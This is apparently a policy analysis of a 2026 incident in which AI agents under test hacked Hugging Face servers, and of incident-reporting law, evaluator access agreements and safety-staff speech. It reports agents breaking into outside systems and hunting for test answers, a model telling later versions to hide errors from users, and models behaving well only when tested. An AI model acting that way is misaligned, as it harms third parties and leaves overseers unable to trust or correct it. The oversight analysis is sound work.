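The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the test. By the time OpenAI connected the two investigations, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters.

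OpenAI notified the EU promptly. It discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and the Commission confirmed three days later that it had received a notification, which is within the Code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach. The Commission did not yet have the power to impose fines, so the threat of a fine can't fully explain the notice. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI had little prospect of keeping its role secret.

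Eight weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and the discovery that agents had attacked another company. Officials would probably have received no legally required report during that time, because the reporting laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. A voluntary report to UK AISI or CAISI in late May would have let outside experts ask why the training run was still going.

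OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". News stories such as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) used the first wording. "Could" suggests that a different response was possible, while "should" admits a mistake, so a regulator who read only one document might misjudge how much the company had conceded. Nothing public shows whether lawyers influenced the wording.

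In June, OpenAI staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate comes from running improved monitors on an incident whose details OpenAI already knew, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform against a new kind of attack.

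#### How well the laws fit

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Experts therefore doubt that it covers the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews story. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The exemption seems less likely to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, than to the research prototype that led the attack.

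American state law fits even less well. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

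The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds. The harm also fell far short of the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is broadly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack most plausibly fits the fourth kind, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw isn't the same as deceiving the developer, and that an attack on a company's servers doesn't show a higher risk of mass casualties.

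California's law does not clearly require a developer to tell the state if its model hacks dozens of another company's servers. New York's law, which closely follows California's definitions, would have the same weakness. A legislature could close the gap by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if no one can show harm. Companies would file more reports, many about trivial events, but officials would have a chance to notice a pattern.

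### Cases that came out late

The activity on the German wiki is an example of an event that didn't fit a company's idea of an incident. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The agents stored results there, exchanged answers and left hints for later agents. Some probed the site for security flaws.

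Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the EU. On 7 September, ABC Color quoted a Commission spokesman who confirmed receiving an incident report but wouldn't say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the case. OpenAI may have filed a report only after the story became public, or Euractiv may have relied on its own earlier coverage.

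Euractiv had firmer evidence about a third case. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggested the company was interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

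The delay was longer in Australia. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The case came up at a hearing in Sydney in October.

Those 84 days include two failures that need different remedies. For at least six weeks, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, and only better monitoring could have shortened that. It then took 10 to 40 days to notify the government, depending on when in August it found out. That second delay would have exceeded a five-day deadline like the Code's, but might not have exceeded California's 15 days.

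Under the reporting duties in the table, developers report to authorities in the EU, California and New York. None of these duties requires a developer to notify a foreign government whose systems its model has entered, although data breach laws might. To learn of such an intrusion, an Australian official therefore has to depend on the company's goodwill, Australian law, or a tip from another government.

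The European Commission has questioned AI companies more since it gained enforcement powers, and by 1 September it had sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws partly on Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. As of mid-October, it had not found that either company broke the law.

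### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. His office alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

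The suit alleges, under general law, that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. An unfair-competition claim can draw on violations of other statutes, but the choice of claims fits the view that SB 53 doesn't cover this kind of event well.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the remedies the state wants, including court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state may count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more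 than the penalties.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed technical report, the independent review, stronger safeguards and the new disclosure framework, and said the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

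He has a point about the rest of the industry. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also admitted after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. But a court can't judge from other companies' failures whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate or its public statements were true. No court had ruled on either claim when the suit was reported in November.

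### Does legal exposure make companies less candid?

The suit could lead lawyers at other AI companies to advise safety staff to write less down, because what a company discloses can be used against it. OpenAI counted its losses of control and gave the number to the state. The attorney general used that number in his press statement, which he could not have done if OpenAI had kept no count. The state also complains that OpenAI lacks transparency, though much of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's own report.

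*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies a little reassurance, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will use the facts in the report against them.

The argument for candour would be stronger if companies had been candid when the legal risk was lower. In the spring and summer of 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone or California had sued, OpenAI decided not to disclose the wiki case, and it acknowledged the RubyGems case only after outsiders had found it. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late. OpenAI set disclosure deadlines after journalists and outside researchers had embarrassed it. The companies may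 already have been worried about lawsuits, so these cases don't prove that enforcement is harmless, but they do suggest that leaving companies alone isn't enough to make them candid.

A penalty for hiding or misdescribing an incident gives a company a reason to be honest, but a penalty based on the facts it reports discourages honesty. The second kind of penalty widens the gap in preferences from the cheap-talk example, so the company's messages become less informative.

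California's first claim is partly about misleading statements, and winning on that point should encourage companies to make accurate ones. The nuisance claim is about the testing itself and is more likely to make companies cautious about what they record. Still, a state can't give up the power to punish dangerous testing just because the tester reported the results. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and a company that could gain immunity by reporting promptly would have less reason to spend money on containment.

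Aviation has a workable compromise in which American pilots can report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty for it. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the regulator can still act on evidence from other sources.

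An AI version of aviation's reporting system could protect companies that promptly report near misses, such as the message board in May, while leaving them liable for attacks on outsiders and for anything they conceal. It would work less well than in aviation, because officials could often guess which company had filed an anonymous report. The law itself would therefore have to provide the protection, set a short deadline for reports and require companies to preserve the logs. Employees who thought their company's report was false would also need a protected way to say so.

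## Giving outside evaluators access to staff and systems

An employee who thinks her company's incident report is false needs to tell someone who can understand the evidence and is allowed to see it. Outside evaluators increasingly fill that role. They know enough about AI models to follow a safety team's argument, they can work under a confidentiality agreement, and they publish work that regulators and legislators can read.

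Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that publishing some of the relevant information would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. The aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems about as well as the company does.

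Outside evaluators had much less access at first. The team that became METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but it couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and had no access to the released version. METR later asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect a release.

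By early 2026, evaluators had more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, it can repeat the exercise even if no one has released a new model.

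### Why testing only the finished model isn't enough

Outside testing used to happen mostly just before a release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered deception, hacking and long stretches of unsupervised work. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing just before release is inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. Staff may use a new model to write code and run experiments long before its release, and the company may never release some models.

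Training can also produce behaviour that the finished model doesn't show. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Apollo points out that testing only the last checkpoint assumes that scheming would still be detectable there. If a model learned to scheme and later learned to hide it, evaluators might still detect the scheming in an earlier checkpoint. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. It also concedes that scheming might be undetectable throughout training, in which case testing earlier checkpoints wouldn't help.

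According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found in its own training records that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI discovered this without outside help, so the case doesn't show that evaluators would have caught something the company missed. But an evaluator who could only question the finished model might never have learned of it.

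A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave well only when tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Records of how staff use the model would also help, since the model is less likely to treat everyday work as a test.

24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë* reports that some researchers, including some at Apollo, have argued that evaluators inside OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That seems possible but far from certain. An evaluator would have had to be looking at the right training run in late May, when OpenAI's own staff first saw the warning signs, and to convince someone with the authority to stop it.

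### What OpenAI allowed in the summer of 2026

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access for two purposes that summer. One was to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The test ran from 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood sent one researcher each. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the premises.

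The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose anything it removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they have not verified this. A legislator who reads the summary can learn that the monitoring had weaknesses, but has little basis for judging how serious they were or whether they remain.

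The other purpose was to investigate the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher initially had two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the output of the agents doing the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

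The investigators produced a useful public account in six days, but they had to rely on AI agents to find out what other AI agents had done. With more time, they could have read more of the records themselves. A team already working inside the company would also have known the systems from the start of the investigation, which is a good reason to arrange access before anything goes wrong.

### Promises in September, negotiations in October

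Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did.

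Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

As Anthropic and OpenAI describe it, the accord requires much less than Amodei asked for. A company could satisfy it with a short assessment of a few safeguards, without letting evaluators talk to staff or look at training. Judging a company's record therefore depends on knowing which of the two promises it claims to be keeping.

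Negotiations over the details were difficult. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA, said Anthropic had become more open as its talks went on. The companies also worried that evaluators' staff might take what they learned to a competitor.

One person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information can be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks. A model's architecture, the basic design of its network, is a plausible example. A new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken any monitoring that depends on reading what it writes. Both competitors and anyone assessing that monitoring would want to know about the design.

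METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR thought evaluators should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

Private interviews matter because an employee may not criticise a manager's decision with a company lawyer in the room. Timely publication also matters. Developers replace their models quickly, so a company could make a critical report irrelevant by reviewing it slowly.

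### How the agreements compare

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The table compares the three agreements with the most detailed public terms. Apollo's terms come partly from quotations in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

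| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
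| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Staff whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic can't veto its findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
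| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing the text | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can disclose a meaningful effect on its conclusions |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access, unless OpenAI grants a request |

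Six people from METR work at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI. METR's team has more freedom to follow up what it finds because its subject is much broader. Apollo's job is to test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo's staff found a serious problem unrelated to subversion, they might not have the access to pursue it.

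OpenAI has said less about the other two assessments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities only within that run, and OpenAI has not specified the terms for access and resources. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement sounds a lot like contract work, and outsiders should probably treat it that way.

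#### Three terms to check

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits Transluce's work. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in a model like the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, it couldn't tell the public. The unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has some authority over the company, but the agreement doesn't provide for sending them to a regulator.

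Anthropic also excludes legally privileged information, so if it investigated an incident through outside lawyers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, METR might lose access to the findings that would explain it. Accounts differ on what the exclusion means. CNA describes customer data, privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes them as things Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because evaluators need to read a document, but not to publish it, to judge whether a company's conclusion is sound.

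The terms also vary among Anthropic's evaluators, because the company is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute. Only METR has the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest, though Anthropic may expand its rights after the review. A legislator who hears that "independent evaluators" have checked a claim about bioweapons should ask whether Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing.

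### When an employee's statement needs the company's confirmation

Under Apollo's agreement, its staff can't publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

The rule has reasonable purposes. An engineer may misremember something, or know only one part of a system and draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. Employees may also talk more freely if their casual remarks can't appear in a public report. And an attested statement is more useful to a regulator than the original remark, because the company has committed itself to it and can face consequences if it is false.

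Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off part of the monitoring for a weekend during training. Apollo has access to monitoring records, so it may be able to confirm this itself. She also says that her manager knew and told the team not to look into it. Probably no log records what the manager knew or said. Apollo can publish that claim only if OpenAI attests to it, and a company facing a lawsuit from California has an obvious reason to refuse.

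So the rule does more harm when evaluators depend on interviews to learn what nobody wrote down than when there are records. OpenAI could also offer to attest to a vaguer statement, such as "monitoring coverage varied during the run", which would be true but would not mention the manager.

When Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation, it also reveals what an employee has said. If only three authorised people could have known it, the company can probably guess which of them talked. An engineer who realises this may say less. Apollo will then have nothing to ask about, so there will be no refusal for anyone to see.

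OpenAI also controls whom Apollo talks to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This doesn't help an engineer with a concern that nobody at Apollo has heard about, because assessors wouldn't know to ask for that person.

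#### What reporting a refusal can do

Apollo's right to report a refusal limits the damage, because OpenAI can't suppress a statement without readers learning that something is missing. How much they learn depends on how fully Apollo can describe what it asked. A report that OpenAI declined to confirm one statement is almost useless, but a regulator who learns that the statement was about who knew the monitoring was off will know which documents to demand and whom to question.

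OpenAI may refuse because the statement is false, because it would reveal a secret, or because its lawyers refuse nearly everything, so readers shouldn't treat a refusal as an admission that the statement is false. Outsiders can infer bad news from silence only when they know that the company has proof it could give, and here they can't be sure of that. The agreement would be better if OpenAI had to say which reason applied.

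An evaluator could also publish a checklist like the one in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, but mark each fact as confirmed, corrected or refused. Readers could then see how many requests the company had refused and whether the refusals were all about the same subject.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Outside evaluators have not so far had the same access as employees. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is strong evidence, because Transluce negotiated the terms and has no obvious reason to understate what it got.

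Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessments were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed to be able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She thinks conversations with staff are important because they help evaluators find out what they have missed. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. (Its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

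Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers that autumn. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company now wanted to abandon it quietly. Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but he also knows better than most critics what the investigators needed.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says by contrast that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking safety claims. OpenAI also says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with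 the assessors over time.

Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets the accord. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge, and takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker promise. He also welcomes the programme, since OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

Both of his points seem right. Access to training records and intermediate checkpoints is a real advance on testing a model shortly before release. But Altman had promised to match Anthropic, and Amodei had proposed ongoing access and evaluators who would check whether a company keeps its commitments. Apollo's and Transluce's terms last months or weeks, and none of the four assessments, as OpenAI describes them, covers the company's commitments.

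Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. That assessment should show whether the November terms were a first step. If Transluce's staff still can't publish anything about internal-only models, it will be hard to attribute the restriction to inexperience.

### Clauses for an access agreement

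The clauses below draw on the best terms in these agreements and on what went wrong under the others. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Subject | Draft clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The evaluator may examine any model that the company is training or using, and sets its own priorities. | Nobody checks a dangerous model because the company never planned to sell it. |
| Systems | The evaluator's staff have the same access as the company's own risk assessors. The company lists every exception, and the evaluator may publish the list. | Readers assume that the evaluator saw everything. |
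| Legal privilege | The company may withhold legal advice, but not original logs or test results. | An incident disappears from view once lawyers run the investigation. |
| Further requests | The company answers a request for more access within five working days. The evaluator may publish the request and the answer. | A slow reply uses up a short assessment. |
| Staff contact | Any employee may speak to the evaluator in private. The company will not ask who did so or punish anyone for it. | The evaluator hears only from people whom the company chose. |
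| Attestation | The company confirms, corrects or refuses to confirm an employee's statement within ten working days. The evaluator may publish the subject of a refusal and the reason for it. | A refusal gives readers nothing to follow up. |
| Publication | The evaluator decides its own conclusions and may publish 30 days after it sends the company a draft. | The company blocks a report, or delays it until the model is obsolete. |
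| Redaction | The company may remove only listed kinds of information and must mark each redaction. The evaluator may say whether it agrees and whether its conclusions depend on the missing text. | The company uses confidentiality to hide embarrassment. |
| Full report | The evaluator gives the unredacted version to the board's safety committee and a named regulator. | Nobody with authority sees the evidence behind the public version. |
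| Emergencies | The evaluator may immediately warn the authorities and anyone in danger. | A confidentiality agreement keeps the evaluator silent during an attack. |
| Fixes | The evaluator may retest any weakness that the company says it has fixed. | The public relies on a repair that no outsider has checked. |
| Company secrets | The evaluator's staff keep secrets on approved devices, disclose conflicts of interest, and wait six months before joining a competitor. | Secrets reach a competitor or a thief. |
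| Evaluator's tests | The company will not copy the evaluator's private tests or train models on them. | A model passes because it has seen the answers. |
| Disputes and ending | Disputes go to the board's safety committee. The company gives 90 days' notice, with reasons, before it ends access. | The team under assessment settles disputes about it, or a critical evaluator suddenly loses access. |

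Some of these terms already exist. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute redactions. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee. Gyges points out that any authority METR has over Anthropic depends on Anthropic's continued consent. The notice period doesn't change that, but it makes a sudden withdrawal harder to explain.

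Companies have good reason for the clause on secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. METR (2026) describes precautions such as restricting most services to preapproved devices and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they are authorised to study. A company should ask any evaluator for a similar description before sharing anything.

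Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both evaluators and developers need privacy, partly because a private test loses its value if the developer learns what it contains. This risk is greater when evaluators work on the company's devices, as they did at OpenAI in the summer, so the agreement should specify who can read the files on those devices.

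The clauses on staff contact and systems will probably meet the most resistance. Internal messages contain personal matters and customer information as well as discussions of safety. Employees who know that outsiders can read a channel may also move their frankest conversations elsewhere, which would leave evaluators and the company's investigators with a less complete record. A company could reasonably give the evaluator access only to channels about training, testing, monitoring and incidents, as long as the evaluator can ask for others.

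An evaluator with little bargaining power won't get all of this, so it should insist first on the right to publish the limits of its access, including every refusal and redaction. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report on Anthropic will describe its scope, access and limitations. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations that METR staff helped to write, according to METR (2025). Readers can discount a narrow assessment if they know how narrow it was. When evaluators have wide access but no right to describe the redactions, as METR and Redwood did when they tested OpenAI's monitoring, readers have to guess what was left out.

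## Deciding what safety staff may say outside the company

An access agreement gives evaluators the right to describe what they saw, but the employees who talk to them have less clear rights to speak. A safety researcher has to work out from her contract, the company's policies and the law whether she may criticise her employer in public, compare methods with an outside expert or warn a regulator.

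### Four kinds of speech

Suppose a safety researcher learns that her company's next model will be harder to monitor. Writing online that she thinks the industry is reckless would be expressing a personal opinion about risk. Going through the test results with METR under an agreement her employer has signed would be an authorised technical exchange. Sending the model's design to a friend at another company would be disclosing confidential information. Telling California's attorney general, with supporting documents, that the company was violating its published safety framework might be a protected report of wrongdoing.

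A company that applies its confidentiality rule to all four will silence opinions that reveal nothing confidential. But if it excuses every disclosure an employee makes for safety's sake, it can't keep a secret. The pressures on her also differ. Part of her pay is probably in shares that "vest", or become hers, over several years.

| | Contract | Communications review | Equity | Fear for her career |
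|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | May forbid criticism, even after she leaves | She needs permission to speak for the company, and sometimes to speak to the press at all | She may keep quiet until her shares vest | Managers may trust her less |
| Authorised exchange | Allows it, within limits that may be vague | Reviewers may cut findings as well as secrets | At risk only if the company decides she went too far | If the limits are unclear, silence is safest |
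| Confidential disclosure | Forbids it | Avoiding review is part of the offence | Dismissal stops further vesting | Other companies may not hire someone who leaks |
| Protected report | The law may override it | Review would reveal the report to the company | The company may withhold shares in retaliation | Retaliation is hard to prove |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An employee whose case drew no coverage might have had to give up either the equity or the right to criticise the company.

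Kokotajlo also described pressure on what researchers could publish while they worked at OpenAI. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of human-level AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to it.

Career fears are the hardest of these pressures to measure, because a dismissal can have several explanations. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, but they think her former coworkers will still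 take it as a warning.

### From "Right to Warn" to "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

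The signatories asked companies to do four things:

- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk.
- Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- Not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would partly decide for themselves when the other routes had failed. Platformer criticised the group for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The complaint is reasonable, since readers need details to judge the accusation, but the signatories' main point was that their contracts kept them from giving those details.

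In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, had coined "pacing" in this sense. In a post quoted by thezvi, she described the letter as a request to the US government to pace AI development and put the number of signatures at 1,386, including her own. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies.

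The count doesn't show how many of the others disagreed, how many were afraid to sign, or what the companies themselves would accept. In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to keep going at full speed. An executive can favour a slowdown without endorsing the employees' request that the government bring it about.

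Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that same month with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, and his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. He left before his equity had vested, so he gave up money to speak. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it is not evidence that his forecast is right. Researchers who resign also lose access to new information, so what they can tell legislators soon goes out of date.

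### Should safety staff say publicly what they think?

Ten months before the pacing letter, company employees and outside researchers argued online about whether safety staff who think the AI race should stop ought to say so publicly.

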